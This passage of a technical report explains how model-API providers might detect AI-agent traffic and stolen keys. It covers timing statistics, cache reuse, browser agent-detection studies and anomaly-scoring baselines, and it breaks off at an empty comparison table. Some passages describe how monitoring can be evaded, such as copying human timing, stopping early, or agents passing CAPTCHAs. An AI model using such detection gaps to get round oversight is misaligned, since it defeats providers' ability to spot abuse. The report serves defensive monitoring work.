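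### Burstiness in three short logs

Burstiness is a standard way to sum up a series of gaps in one number. If the gaps have mean m and standard deviation s, then

B = (s − m) / (s + m).

B is −1 when all the gaps are equal, is about 0 when requests arrive at random at a constant average rate, and approaches 1 when a few very long gaps interrupt many short ones. Each of the invented logs below has eight gaps, measured from the start of one request to the start of the next.

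| Operator | Gaps in seconds | m | s | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (the lawyer, with one phone call) | 40, 65, 30, 90, 50, 600, 45, 80 | 125 | 180.5 | 0.18 |
| Script (one review at a time) | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 | 2.25 | 0.43 | −0.68 |
| Agent (with one wait for its user) | 6, 9, 5, 7, 8, 84, 6, 11 | 17 | 25.4 | 0.20 |
| The same agent, first five gaps only | 6, 9, 5, 7, 8 | 7 | 1.41 | −0.66 |

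The agent scores almost the same as the lawyer over the whole log but almost the same as the script within a single turn, so which one it resembles depends on where the provider starts and stops counting.

The lawyer's score also depends heavily on the phone call. Without it, her score falls to −0.48, which is closer to the script's score than to her original one. The number of gaps also limits the score. The standard deviation of eight gaps can't exceed √7 (about 2.6) times their mean, so B can't exceed 0.45 however long the phone call lasts. Scores are therefore only comparable between logs with similar numbers of gaps.

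B also doesn't measure speed, since doubling every gap leaves it unchanged. The mean gap separates these three logs much better, at 125, 2.25 and 17 seconds. But a script that summarises long reports could easily average 17 seconds, and an agent with slow tools could average 125.

Real traffic can reverse the expected pattern. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied 3.54 billion requests to models on Alibaba's cloud and measured burstiness by the ratio s/m, which is above 1 exactly when B is above 0. Requests to a role-playing model came mostly from people using chat apps and were not bursty. Requests to a large general-purpose model often were, probably because programs submitted them in batches.

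The reversal comes from pooling thousands of people's requests into one stream. Their pauses overlap and disappear, but a batch from a single program still stands out. B can therefore be sensible for one person's account but misleading for an account that many people share. The scores also change over time. The general-purpose model's traffic was bursty on Monday and Tuesday but steadier by Thursday. Xiang and colleagues traced most such changes to a few large clients and found that most clients behaved stably. This is encouraging for building baselines, but the data predate the growth in agent traffic during 2026.

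### Entropy tests

Entropy measures how unpredictable the gaps are. To calculate it, one sorts the gaps into ranges and takes the share p of gaps in each range. The entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

The gaps can be sorted into three ranges: under 10 seconds, 10 to 60 seconds, and over 60 seconds. All the script's gaps fall in the first range, so its entropy is 0. The lawyer has four gaps in each of the other two, which gives 1 bit. The agent has six short gaps, one medium and one long, which gives 1.06 bits. As before, the agent's entropy is close to the lawyer's, but its first five gaps alone would give 0, the same as the script.

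Plain entropy ignores the order of the gaps between requests. A program that alternates between gaps of 5 and 50 seconds has an entropy of 1 bit, even though each gap is predictable from the one before. The entropy rate accounts for order by measuring how uncertain the next gap is given the earlier ones, so it is 0 for this program.

Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, in *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, used the entropy rate to detect spam bots in Yahoo! chat rooms. They collected 1,440 hours of logs in 2007 and found 14 types of bot. Some posted at fixed intervals, such as about every 40 or 105 seconds. Others varied the delay, choosing among 40, 64 and 88 seconds or picking any time between 45 and 125 seconds. These timers did not reproduce the heavy tail of human delays, which included many short pauses and a few extremely long ones. The entropy classifier,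 which used message timing and size, was better at catching unfamiliar bots than a second classifier that used message content. But it needed more messages to reach a decision, so someone who used a stolen API key briefly could stop before it had enough data.

These results apply better to scripts than to agents. A script on a timer sends requests at predictable intervals, but the gaps between an agent's requests depend on how long its tools and its user take, and both delays are heavy-tailed. The labelling method is also outdated. Gianvecchio and colleagues labelled users by reading their conversations and treated intelligent replies as the main sign of a person, but a language model would now pass that test.

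Entropy also has little to do with whether the rules permit the use. *Modeling Decisions in Blockchain Analytics* (2026) compared the timing of ordinary blockchain users with that of two kinds of bot: trading bots that profit from the order of transactions, and sets of fake accounts. Median timing entropy was 3.33 for the ordinary users and 3.17 for both kinds of bot. The test found a modest difference between ordinary users and bots, and almost no difference between the two kinds of bot.

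An abuser can also copy human timing, but this makes bulk collection much slower. Khilar simulated workers that paused for as long as real, lightly used accounts did. These workers kept only 11% to 15% of the throughput of workers that didn't copy human timing. The slowdown would matter much less to a thief who wants to run a single agent on a stolen key.

### Hours of the day and days of the week

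People stop work at night and at weekends. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) bases a rule for web servers on this, since machines often send requests for more than five days in a row, while people usually stop at the weekend. The rule works better for a crawler that never stops than for the retailer's script, which is busy for only part of each night.

The hours when an agent is active depend on how its owner uses it. If a developer gives it tasks during the day, it runs during office hours, and if she leaves it a long job in the evening, it runs through the night. This may be why the Chutes traffic kept a clear rhythm all year, busiest on weekday afternoons and evenings in Universal Time, although much of it probably came from programs. An account that a company shares among its staff may have no quiet hours if the company has offices on several continents.

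An account's daily rhythm can be more useful for checking whether its use is authorised. If an account has worked European office hours for a year and its busy period moves by eight hours, someone in another time zone may have the key. The customer may also have opened an office there, so the change justifies little more than checking the network addresses.

### Length, context and tools

Agents typically send long requests and receive short answers. In the TraceLab data, the median model call included about 119,000 tokens of earlier context, added 875 new ones and produced 214. A person who pastes in a long contract and asks a yes-or-no question can produce the same proportions, and a script that sorts long documents does so on every call. An agent differs from both because the context it resends grows a little with every request.

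The provider can see this growth in its cache, which it can use whenever a new request begins with the same text as a recent one. In TraceLab, the cache supplied 95.7% of input tokens. *SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of input was reusable in two computing clusters that serve Alibaba's coding-agent subscribers, compared with 54% to 62% in earlier measurements of chat. The chat figures are fairly high because a chat program also resends the conversation. A script that starts every request with the same instruction can reuse some input too, but the reused part doesn't grow.

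A drop in cache reuse can mark a person's return. In TraceLab, 97.5% of input came from the cache after a tool result and 84.4% after a user's message, because some users had stayed away until the provider cleared the cache. Misses began after about five minutes and were almost certain after an hour. The signal therefore depends partly on how long the provider keeps its cache. If the provider kept it longer, reuse would rise on many accounts at once and every baseline for reuse would be out of date.

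Session length is a less dependable sign of an agent than it seems. The sessions that Wang and colleagues reconstructed from Alibaba data averaged 2.3 turns, compared with 33 in a public set of Codex benchmark runs and 112 for agentic keys on OpenRouter. The Alibaba data cover only two hours, which must have cut some sessions short, and OpenRouter's figure partly reflects its own scoring.

Agents also compact their context, which makes simple rules about length unreliable. When the context becomes too long, the agent asks the model to summarise it and continues from the summary. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 compactions in their coding-agent sessions, and 99% of them shortened the context by more than 70%. The average compaction request had 176,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. An account that normally receives a few hundred tokens at a time will occasionally receive thousands,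 and its input length will then fall sharply, even though the operator hasn't changed.

The most direct evidence of an agent is a long run of requests in which each one returns the result of the previous tool call. This pattern is hard to explain in any other way. A list of tools is not enough, because ordinary programs also define tools, for instance to get answers in a fixed format. The first request of a session can also identify the agent program, because users of the same program share much of the standing instructions, tool descriptions and similar material in it. Such material made up 99.7% of the first request in one session that Chang and colleagues followed.

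In judging whether an account's use is permitted, which tools its agent has matters more than whether it has any. Most tool calls in TraceLab ran commands, read files or edited them. An account whose agent instead has a port scanner and a password cracker deserves a closer look, although security testers have those tools too.

### The remaining signals

Retries mostly reflect the customer's software. When a provider refuses a request because the account has exceeded its rate limit, common client libraries wait and try again with the same key. Legitimate and abusive clients both do this, as Khilar notes, so retrying doesn't distinguish them. The waits also add gaps between requests that the operator did not choose, and a provider should remove these before calculating burstiness. Refusals for lack of permission are more informative, because an established program rarely attempts actions its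 key doesn't allow, whereas a thief testing what a stolen key can do often will.

The choice of model is weak evidence of who is operating an account. On Chutes, users returned fastest to MiniMax-M2.5, a model popular for coding agents, and slowest to DeepSeek R1, which writes long answers that people may stop to read. These are averages, and both people and agents can use either model. Suddenly trying many models is better evidence of a thief, but Nixon and colleagues show a heavy user who kept to a few models for most of a month and briefly tried many others, as a customer comparing models might.

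Client programs usually name themselves in a header of each request, but the sender can put anything in that header. The network address is harder to fake because the response must reach it, although a proxy can hide the real origin. HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) warns that neither is usually enough to identify an agent. The company sells a more elaborate method, but its warning also holds for APIs. For example, a coding agent on a developer's laptop has the same address as the developer. The address is more useful for authorisation than for identifying agents, especially when the customer has told the provider which addresses to expect.

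Topic, by contrast, is a poor guide to who sent a request. A contract question looks the same whether the lawyer or her agent sends it, and a thief may ask one too. But most rules about use concern the purpose of the requests, and only their content is direct evidence of that. Content still doesn't settle the hard cases from the previous section, such as security tests and the dating-app characters.

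### When the provider keeps no content or a reseller stands in between

Some customers have agreements under which the provider does not keep their prompts and answers, so the log lacks the topic, tool definitions and tool results. It can still include times, total and cached token counts, the model, errors, the client header and the network address. If the agreement allows it, the provider could also record a few facts while processing the request, such as whether the last entry was a tool result, and then discard the text.

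Researchers have found two ways to reassemble conversations without their text. Nixon and colleagues used token counts. If a request has 5,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, and the same user soon sends the same model a request with 5,600 input tokens, the second probably continues the first with 400 tokens added. They search the user's ten most recent requests for the closest fit. This method fails when compaction shrinks the input. It also fails when Codex makes smaller cuts, as it often does when its user returns. Those smaller cuts affected 31% of the user-initiated calls in TraceLab.

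Wang and colleagues' log holds a hash, a short code computed from the text, for every 512 tokens of a prompt. A later request continues an earlier one if it begins with the same series of hashes and its turn number is one higher. Matching hashes is more reliable than comparing lengths, and it also shows when many requests share a long opening instruction. It can miss prompts too short to fill a 512-token block.

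If a reseller forwards its customers' requests under its own account, the provider still receives the content, but the network address and often the client header are the reseller's. The gaps between requests, daily rhythm, number of simultaneous requests and choice of models become a mixture of many customers' habits, and the reseller's software may add its own retries. A cloud company that runs the model on its own servers may not pass any request records to the model's developer. Wang and colleagues note that one user ID in their data can represent a whole organisation, so different users' habits can be mixed, to a lesser degree, even without a reseller.

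Hashes can still separate conversations within a reseller's traffic, because each conversation has its own history. Token counts are a poor substitute on a busy account. At the largest Chutes account's rate of 114 requests a second, the ten most recent requests cover less than a tenth of a second. An agent typically needs several seconds to take its next step, and by then the request it continues would be hundreds of places back in the log.

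## What bot detection in the browser has shown

Researchers have tested agent detection more thoroughly on websites than on model APIs. In five studies from 2026, researchers sent AI agents to websites and tried to recognise them from their behaviour, software or network connections. The best scores were close to perfect. These were browsing agents, which open web pages, click and fill in forms on a user's behalf. A website can run a script in the visitor's browser that records every keystroke and pointer movement, but a model API can't. How far these results apply to APIs therefore depends on which signals produced the high scores.

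Most of the studies report an F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate).

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1. The detector in the earlier example, with 20% precision and an 80% detection rate, would score 0.32. When a classifier sorts visitors into several kinds, researchers usually average the F1 scores for all the kinds, which gives macro-F1. Mistaking one agent for another lowers this average, even though the mistake may not matter to a website operator who only needs to know whether a visitor is a person.

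### Pointer movement and typing

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website with a flight-booking form, a shop and a discussion forum. They sent seven agents there 1,000 times each, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet. They also asked 56 students to do the same tasks on their own computers. A script recorded 50 features of behaviour, such as the time between keystrokes, and 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size and installed fonts.

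The researchers trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, on 80% of the recordings and tested it on the rest. It scored 0.82 using browser features alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone, and it made no errors using both. The agents' behaviour was easy to recognise because the pointer always appeared at the next target without moving there. Several agents pasted whole passages of text, and those that typed averaged from 1.4 milliseconds (Manus) to 9.5 milliseconds (Skyvern) between keystrokes. The students typed far more slowly and less regularly.

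Wang and colleagues also switched on the AI-bot controls in Cloudflare's free plan, which blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus. These controls mainly block bots that Cloudflare already knows by name, and they probably blocked Manus because it identifies itself. FP-Agent detected all seven, but the researchers had trained it on the same agents, which gave it an advantage in the comparison.

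In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of features needed to detect one. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers from a program. Their human data came from a public dataset of people solving CAPTCHAs, and they simulated the older bots.

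Researchers first trained four detectors on only people and bots, as most existing products do. Three of them misclassified between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth caught every agent session. When the researchers added agents to the training data as a third class, the new classifiers caught every agent session in 30 test runs.

They then trained 9,401 classifiers, one for every combination of up to five of the 17 features. Two features were enough to catch every agent with 99.4% precision: the number of mouse-movement events per second and how often the pointer jumped just before a click. A classifier using a single feature also caught every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor an agent. Its precision was 33% because the test had equal numbers of people, bots and agents.

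Choudhary and colleagues trace the signal to the automation software. Playwright makes the browser click a button without producing the stream of small movements that comes from a physical mouse. Detection still worked when the researchers disguised the pointer's path, as long as the agent acted through Playwright. They had also expected agents to be recognisable by the pauses in which a model decides what to do next, and designed four timing features to measure those pauses. The detector still caught every agent without these features.

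This result may be partly due to differences between the tasks. Solving a CAPTCHA involves a lot of mouse movement, while many of the agents' tasks involved reading or filling in forms. The researchers repeated the test without the features most obviously tied to the task, such as typing speed, and still caught every agent. But they kept the mouse-event rate, which could differ between a CAPTCHA and a form.

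### Network connections and request headers

A server can collect some fingerprints without running a script in the browser. When a program opens a connection encrypted with the TLS protocol, it first sends a message listing the encryption methods it supports, and the contents of this message depend on the program's software. A model API receives this message and then the request's headers, which also differ between programs.

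*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) used such fingerprints without any data on typing or pointer movement. The researchers set up test websites with different defences and collected 1,383 visits from six web agents, several older automation tools and themselves. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, got past every defence, including CAPTCHAs. The researchers could still recognise the agents from their fingerprints.

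| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| TLS message | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| TLS message and network address | 81% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93% |
| All of these | 99% |

The 81% combines very different results for agents that run in the cloud and those that run on a user's computer. The classifier identified every cloud agent correctly when it used the address and TLS message together. It confused the local agents with each other and with people, because all of them used the same computers and connections, and often the same browser. Scripts that inspected the browser separated most of the local agents, for example by checking which permissions the browser reported. The human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux machines, so the study provides little evidence of how often the method would misjudge ordinary visitors.

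Checking whether traffic came from a data centre was also of little use for detecting the cloud versions of Browser Use and Skyvern. Both can send traffic through home internet connections, and a commercial address service classified only 1% to 2% of the addresses these versions used as belonging to data centres.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) compared the different kinds of evidence directly. They ran six agents 30 times each, recruited 30 people, and collected 30 sessions from each of three traditional crawlers. A classifier choosing among all ten kinds of visitor was right 77% of the time using TLS, 82% using request headers and 86% using the timing of requests. It was right every time using pointer and keyboard behaviour, but that test left out the crawlers, which don't run scripts.

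The crawlers were the easiest to recognise from their connections because they don't use a browser. The agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical TLS messages and headers, and the classifier never correctly identified Google's from either type of data. The classifier recognised people with an F1 score of 0.97 from TLS and 0.95 from headers, but it may have learned to recognise the researchers' laptop, which all the participants used. Without the features most closely tied to a particular machine, the TLS score fell to 0.84 and the header score to 0.94.

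Browser Use and Skyvern listed their encryption methods in a different order from the other four agents. Kang and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the machines' processors, because Chrome changes the order depending on the hardware. If so, moving an agent to another server could change its fingerprint.

### Timing and the order of actions

Kang and colleagues calculated nine timing features, such as the average gap between requests and the time spent on each page. From these, the classifier identified the crawlers almost perfectly and OpenAI's agent with an F1 score of 0.95. Its score was lowest for people, at 0.54, perhaps because their pace varies so much. Macro-F1 stayed at around 0.3 over the first 30 requests of a session, so the 86% accuracy requires data from the whole visit.

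Timing and action order can also reveal which model is operating an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models on Wikipedia and Amazon, with two sets of tasks on each site. All the models used the same harness, the program that shows a model the page and turns its answers into clicks and keystrokes. The study included no human visitors, and the classifier only had to identify the model. Its macro-F1 was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

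Timing was the most useful evidence, especially how much the pauses varied and how long the agent waited before its first action. The sequence and position of actions also helped. In a smaller test with three models, the classifier scored 0.80 to 0.85 using timing alone and 0.70 to 0.73 using the actions alone, even though the researchers had switched to different software to run the models. Here, too, the classifier needed a fairly long record, as its average score on all 14 models was 0.27 after 10 events, such as clicks and scrolls, and 0.72 after 100.

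### What Cloudflare and Akamai say they measure

Companies that protect websites have begun to sell behavioural detection aimed at AI agents. Cloudflare began rolling out its product, Precursor, on 13 July 2026, according to the company's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Precursor adds a script to a customer's web pages that collects data throughout each visit, whereas a CAPTCHA checks the visitor only once.

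Elmore and Wolters, in *Introducing Precursor*, list the main signals as pointer movement, typing rhythm, which part of the page is active and whether the page is visible. The software also checks these signals against each other, since keystrokes, for example, should occur only when a text box is active. They argue that a bot can look human for a few seconds but that this is hard to keep up for a whole session. This is plausible, and FP-Agent's scores also rose as it had more of a visit to analyse, levelling off after about three minutes. But both authors write for Cloudflare, and they give no detection or false-alarm rates. The comparison in which Cloudflare caught one of seven agents doesn't show how well Precursor works either, because it tested the free plan and not Precursor.

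Akamai, another large web-security company, describes a model for visits that contain very few mouse events. Akamai treats the events like words in a sentence and uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to learn how they relate. Akamai says agents often leave gaps of two to three seconds between mouse events while their model generates the next action. The people the system wrongly flags tend to open a page, click one link and leave. Akamai expects to reduce these errors by adding more timing data, but people who know exactly what they want will always produce short, direct records.

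### New agents, new sites and real people

A detector in use will meet agents, pages and people that were not in its training data. The five studies tested this unevenly.

| Study | Visitors | Unseen agents | Unseen sites or tasks | Unseen people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, FP-Agent | 7 agents, 56 students | Not tested | New task on the same site: behaviour scored 0.63 to 0.80 | Not tested separately |
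| Fayolle and colleagues | 6 agents, older tools, the researchers | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Kang and colleagues | 6 agents, 3 crawlers, 30 people | Not tested | Not tested | Tested, but all on the researchers' laptop |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 14 models, no people | New models: usually better than guessing; new harness: about as good as guessing | New site: 0.26 to 0.30 | No people in the study |
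| Choudhary and colleagues | 1 agent, CAPTCHA solvers, simulated bots | Three of four detectors trained without agents missed 30% to 39% | Not tested | Not tested separately |

The drop in FP-Agent's score on a new task overstates how much worse it became at detecting agents, because the score also counts mistaking one agent for another. Using browser features as well as behaviour kept the score at 0.93 or higher. But each agent ran on the same few systems in every task, so the browser features could have helped identify the agent partly by its computer.

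The drop was much steeper in the test by Lugoloobi and colleagues. With six models to tell apart, a classifier trained on one harness scored 0.10 to 0.21 on the other, where guessing would score 0.17. Training on both harnesses brought the score back to 0.74 to 0.81. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested whether the classifier could detect models it hadn't been trained on. The AUC was above 0.6 for most models and reached 0.84 for the best, but for one model it fell below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. That model was also the easiest to identify when it was in the training data, so a high score on familiar agents doesn't predict success on new ones.

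Agents' behaviour also changes. Wang and colleagues recorded ChatGPT Agent pasting text into forms, while Kang and colleagues recorded OpenAI's agent typing character by character. The two teams used different versions and different pages. A rule based on pasting would have detected the agent in only one of the two studies.

The human samples are too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of misjudging none of n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a detector that misjudges none of 30 people could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 10%. A perfect result on 56 students would still allow a rate of about 5%. At that rate, a company with 10,000 human customers could wrongly flag about 500 of them, even if they behaved just like the students.

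Many social scientists used Botometer to estimate how likely a Twitter account was to be automated. *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research* (Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, 2020) tracked Botometer's scores over three months for 4,134 accounts already known to belong to people or bots. Botometer labelled many real people as bots and missed many bots, and it was less accurate for accounts in German than in English. Scores for the same account also changed over time, so even a cautious threshold mislabelled both people and bots.

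*Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection* (Hays, Schutzman and colleagues, 2023) examined the data used to train bot detectors. Simple rules using only a few features did nearly as well as the best detectors on most of the datasets. The detectors had mostly learned how each dataset was collected, and those trained on some datasets did poorly on others, even when trained on several combined.

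The browser studies show some of the same signs as the Twitter studies. Choudhary and colleagues needed only two features to tell agents from humans, and their human and agent data came from different sources. Their result has a better explanation than most of the Twitter results, because Playwright clicks without moving a mouse. It should hold for other agents that use Playwright in the same way, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for agents that control the computer differently.

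### What carries over to a model API

The signals behind the perfect scores do not exist on a model API. An agent's keystrokes and clicks go to the website it is visiting, while its requests to the model go to the provider over a separate connection. A provider also couldn't simply install Precursor on its API, because Cloudflare designed Precursor to evaluate browser sessions, and an API client doesn't load a page where its script could run.

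Client fingerprints also work on an API, but they are probably less useful there for telling people from agents. On a website, a visitor without an ordinary browser is suspicious. Hardly anyone connects to an API through a browser, and the lawyer's chat program, the retailer's script and a coding agent may all send their requests with the same library, in which case their TLS messages would be identical. Fayolle and colleagues had the same problem with local agents, which they could not separate from people by address and TLS. A change of fingerprint on one account could still be a sign of theft, since a thief may use different software from the customer, but a software update would also change it.

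The evidence on timing is mixed. Kang and colleagues achieved their 86% accuracy on page visits, in which a browser requests images and scripts in bursts, and timing identified people less well than any other group. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that timing helped to tell models apart, but an API provider already knows which model it is running. Neither study tested whether timing can distinguish a tool's delay from a person's, which is the harder problem for a provider.

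The order of actions looks more promising. If the provider keeps the content of requests, its record of tool calls is more detailed than a website's record of clicks. The classifier's failure on a new harness suggests that the harness strongly shapes an agent's behaviour, so a provider might notice when an account switches from one agent program to another. Nobody has yet shown this on API traffic, and the test compared only two harnesses.

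Kang and colleagues mention AgentPrint, a system that identifies AI agents from the timing and volume of encrypted traffic between a user and an agent. This is closer to API traffic than activity on a web page is, but it is not the traffic between an agent and its model. None of the five browser studies measured traffic to a model API, or tested timing, client fingerprints and action order together without pointer movement or typing. There is therefore no good evidence that the signals available to an API provider are enough to identify agents reliably, and there is considerable reason to expect more errors than in the browser.

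Unlike most websites, an API provider can compare an account's traffic with months of that account's history, so it doesn't need a fingerprint that works for every agent everywhere. The results from Wikipedia and Amazon give some support to this approach, because behaviour was much easier to recognise on a site the classifiers had been trained on, and an account's history is the closest match a provider has for its current traffic. Classifiers trained on one site failed on the other, but those trained on both kinds of task from the same site scored between 0.71 and 0.81 there.

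## Building and maintaining a baseline

An account's history is a useful guide only if it is clean and the account keeps doing similar work. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (Ghantasala, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026), based on work at the bank Wells Fargo, describes a full procedure for turning a history of logins to a company's software into alerts. In a test on real logins, the procedure ranked attacks slightly worse than two simple baselines did, so the paper is more useful for its steps than as evidence that they work. Most of the steps carry over to a model API.

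Suppose a firm of 12 developers sends 3,000 requests on an average weekday, with a standard deviation of 400. One Monday it sends 21,000, which gives

z = (21,000 − 3,000) / 400 = 45.

The team may have started using a coding agent, or someone may have stolen one of its keys. The score is 45 either way.

### Choosing what to baseline

A baseline can describe a key, a person, a workload or a whole organisation. A small theft from one key is easier to detect against that key's baseline than against the whole firm's. If each of the 12 developers has a key and their usage varies independently, one key averages 250 requests a day with a standard deviation of 400/√12, or about 115. A thief who adds 400 requests a day to one key raises the firm's score by 1 and that key's score by 3.5. If the thief has all 12 keys and adds 100 requests a day to each, every key's score rises by less than 1, while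 the firm's rises by 3, so it makes sense to keep baselines at both levels.

A workload, such as the retailer's nightly review sorting, is often the steadiest unit for a baseline, but a provider can recognise one only if the customer gives it a separate key or workspace. Individual people are even harder to recognise, since several may use the same key.

The features come from the request log. Ghantasala and colleagues sort theirs into four groups: whether a value is new for the user, how rare it is, how recent activity compares with the usual rate, and how the user compares with peers. For rarity they use

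−ln((n + 1) / (N + K)),

where n is how often the value appeared in the window, N is the number of events and K is the number of distinct values. If the firm's last 30,000 requests came from three client programs, one that sent 299 of them scores 4.6, and a program that has never appeared before scores 10.3.

The features tracked should also depend on who is meant to use the key. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tracks new devices and activity at unusual hours for people, but new connections and unusual call volumes for machine accounts.

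Ghantasala and colleagues use a history window of 14 days by default, which gives the firm ten weekdays to compare with Monday. A short window adapts quickly to honest changes in behaviour, but it also quickly absorbs a thief's behaviour into the baseline. In their test, a 7-day window ranked attacks better overall than a 21-day one, but the 21-day window put more attacks among the ten highest-scoring cases each day, so the test does not settle which length is best.

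### The robust z-score

Suppose the firm's ten weekday counts, in ascending order, were 2,300, 2,550, 2,700, 2,870, 2,975, 3,025, 3,130, 3,300, 3,450 and 3,700. Their mean is 3,000 and their standard deviation is 400. A robust z-score replaces these with the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from the median:

robust z = (today's count − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

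The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable with an ordinary z-score when the data follow a bell curve. Here the median is 3,000 and the MAD is 300, so Monday scores 18,000/445, or about 40.

The two versions differ much more on Tuesday. Suppose the account sends 21,000 requests again, and Monday's count has replaced the oldest count in the window, 3,025. This raises the mean to 4,798 and the standard deviation to 5,416, so the ordinary z-score falls from 45 to 3.0, which makes Tuesday look far less unusual than Monday. The robust score is still 32.

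The same formula can compare the firm with a peer group. If similar firms already using the coding agent send a median of 19,000 requests a day, with a MAD of 4,000, Monday's 21,000 requests score only 0.3. That volume would be normal for agents, but a thief could be running the same agent.

A robust z-score suits a single feature with a short history, and an analyst can immediately see why a score is high. However, the baseline must come from comparable traffic. Cloudflare's *Training a million models per day to save customers of all sizes* (2024) describes a meal-delivery site that is busy at mealtimes and quiet at night. A single threshold for the whole day must be high enough to allow for the peaks, so it misses small attacks at night. Forecasting the daily pattern helps, but it doesn't account for surges from a flash sale or a popular link. Cloudflare concluded that no threshold on volume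 alone would work for all its customers.

### Distances for correlated features

Suppose a careful thief adds only 400 requests a day to the firm's account but asks for long answers. The firm normally receives 900,000 output tokens a day, with a standard deviation of 120,000. The thief's answers average 900 tokens each, so they add 360,000 tokens a day. This puts requests one standard deviation above average and output tokens three standard deviations above. A very busy day could also raise output tokens that much, but requests would normally rise with them.

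The Mahalanobis distance takes account of this relationship. For a list of features x, it is

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)),

where μ holds the usual averages and Σ, the covariance matrix, records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With two features whose z-scores are z₁ and z₂ and whose correlation is r, this becomes

D = √((z₁² − 2r z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)).

If the correlation between requests and output tokens is 0.9, the thief's day, with scores of 1 and 3, gives D = 4.9. A day of honest use with scores of 3 on both features gives D = 3.1.

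Cloudflare uses this distance to detect attacks that flood websites with traffic. It chose about a dozen features that barely depend on traffic volume, such as the mix of visitors' browsers, so that they would stay roughly the same during a surge of legitimate visitors. For the developers' account, similar features could be the share of input read from the cache or the mix of models. These would not prevent a false alarm about the coding agent, though, because adopting an agent changes the kind of requests as well as their number.

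The method needs a fair amount of data. With 12 features, the covariance matrix Σ has 78 separate variances and covariances, and ten daily records are too few to calculate the distance. Cloudflare divides four weeks into five-minute intervals, which gives it about 8,000 records per website. Cloudflare also drops combinations of features that barely vary, because they proved too sensitive. An account that has always used one network address has no variation in that feature, so a new address needs a "never seen before" flag instead.

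The Mahalanobis distance suits an account with plenty of steady traffic whose features normally rise and fall together. It works less well when an account alternates between quite different kinds of work, because the average then lies between them.

### Isolation forests and autoencoders

An isolation forest doesn't need an average. It rests on the idea that random cuts will separate an unusual record from the others sooner than an ordinary one:

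```
repeat 200 times:
    draw a random sample of n past records
    until each record is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit:
        pick a random feature
        pick a random cut between its lowest and highest values
        split the group at the cut
for a new record:
    h = the average number of cuts before it is alone
    score = 2^(−h / c(n))
```

Here c(n) is the average number of cuts expected for n records, about 10.2 when n is 256. A record that takes four cuts scores 0.76, and one that takes 12 scores 0.44. Scores near 1 indicate anomalies.

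This method works with features on different scales and with several separate kinds of normal behaviour. It is a poor measure of how far a value lies outside the past range, because it makes all its cuts within that range. A forest trained on the ten weekday request counts alone would give 21,000 the same score as 3,700, the busiest day in the window. A provider that uses this method should also keep a robust z-score for volume.

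An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a few numbers and then rebuilds the record from them. The score is the error, Σ(x − x̂)², where x is the original record and x̂ is the rebuilt one. An autoencoder can learn more complicated relationships than the Mahalanobis distance, and some versions learn sequences, but it needs more data and tuning, and its scores are hard to explain to an analyst or a customer. It makes most sense for very large accounts, or when a provider trains one model on many similar accounts.

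For agents, modelling the order of events may be more useful than modelling their timing. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* describes a model that ignores timing and raises an alert when an event is not among those likely to follow the previous one. A faster test server would change the gaps between an agent's requests but usually not the order in which the agent reads files, edits them and runs tests.

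### Combining scores and updating the baseline

On the Monday of the example, requests, tokens and spending all rise together, so adding their scores would count one change three times. An analyst can avoid this by converting each score to its rank among past scores and taking the highest rank in each of three groups: volume, the make-up of requests, and access (addresses and client programs). Keeping the groups separate also lets the analyst distinguish high volume with familiar access from a change in both.

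Ghantasala and colleagues instead give all the features to one isolation forest, then use experts' rules and a second classifier to identify the type of threat. They recalculate baselines daily and retrain the forest weekly. Flagged events stay out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. They then return harmless events to the baseline and keep attacks as labelled examples.

This quarantine only works if someone reviews the firm's new agent. Otherwise, every weekday will score about 40 and the baseline will never include the new routine. Once the firm has confirmed the agent, the provider should start a new window instead of mixing the old days with the new. As the Tuesday calculation showed, a mixed window has such a large spread that even 21,000 requests look nearly normal.

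Analysts' decisions can also reduce repeat alerts. Splunk's *Reduce False Alerts* describes a model that compares new alerts with those an analyst has marked as false. In a demonstration on artificial data, one mark led the model to flag 37 of 49 similar alerts as false over the following days. One wrong mark could therefore hide a lot of real abuse. The model doesn't update when an analyst removes a mark, so a person has to correct the alerts it has already labelled.

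### Telling the new agent from the stolen key

The comparison below covers two cases that each add 18,000 requests. In the first, all 12 developers adopt a coding agent. In the second, a thief runs the same agent on one developer's API key.

| Feature | Team adopts the agent | Thief uses one key | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
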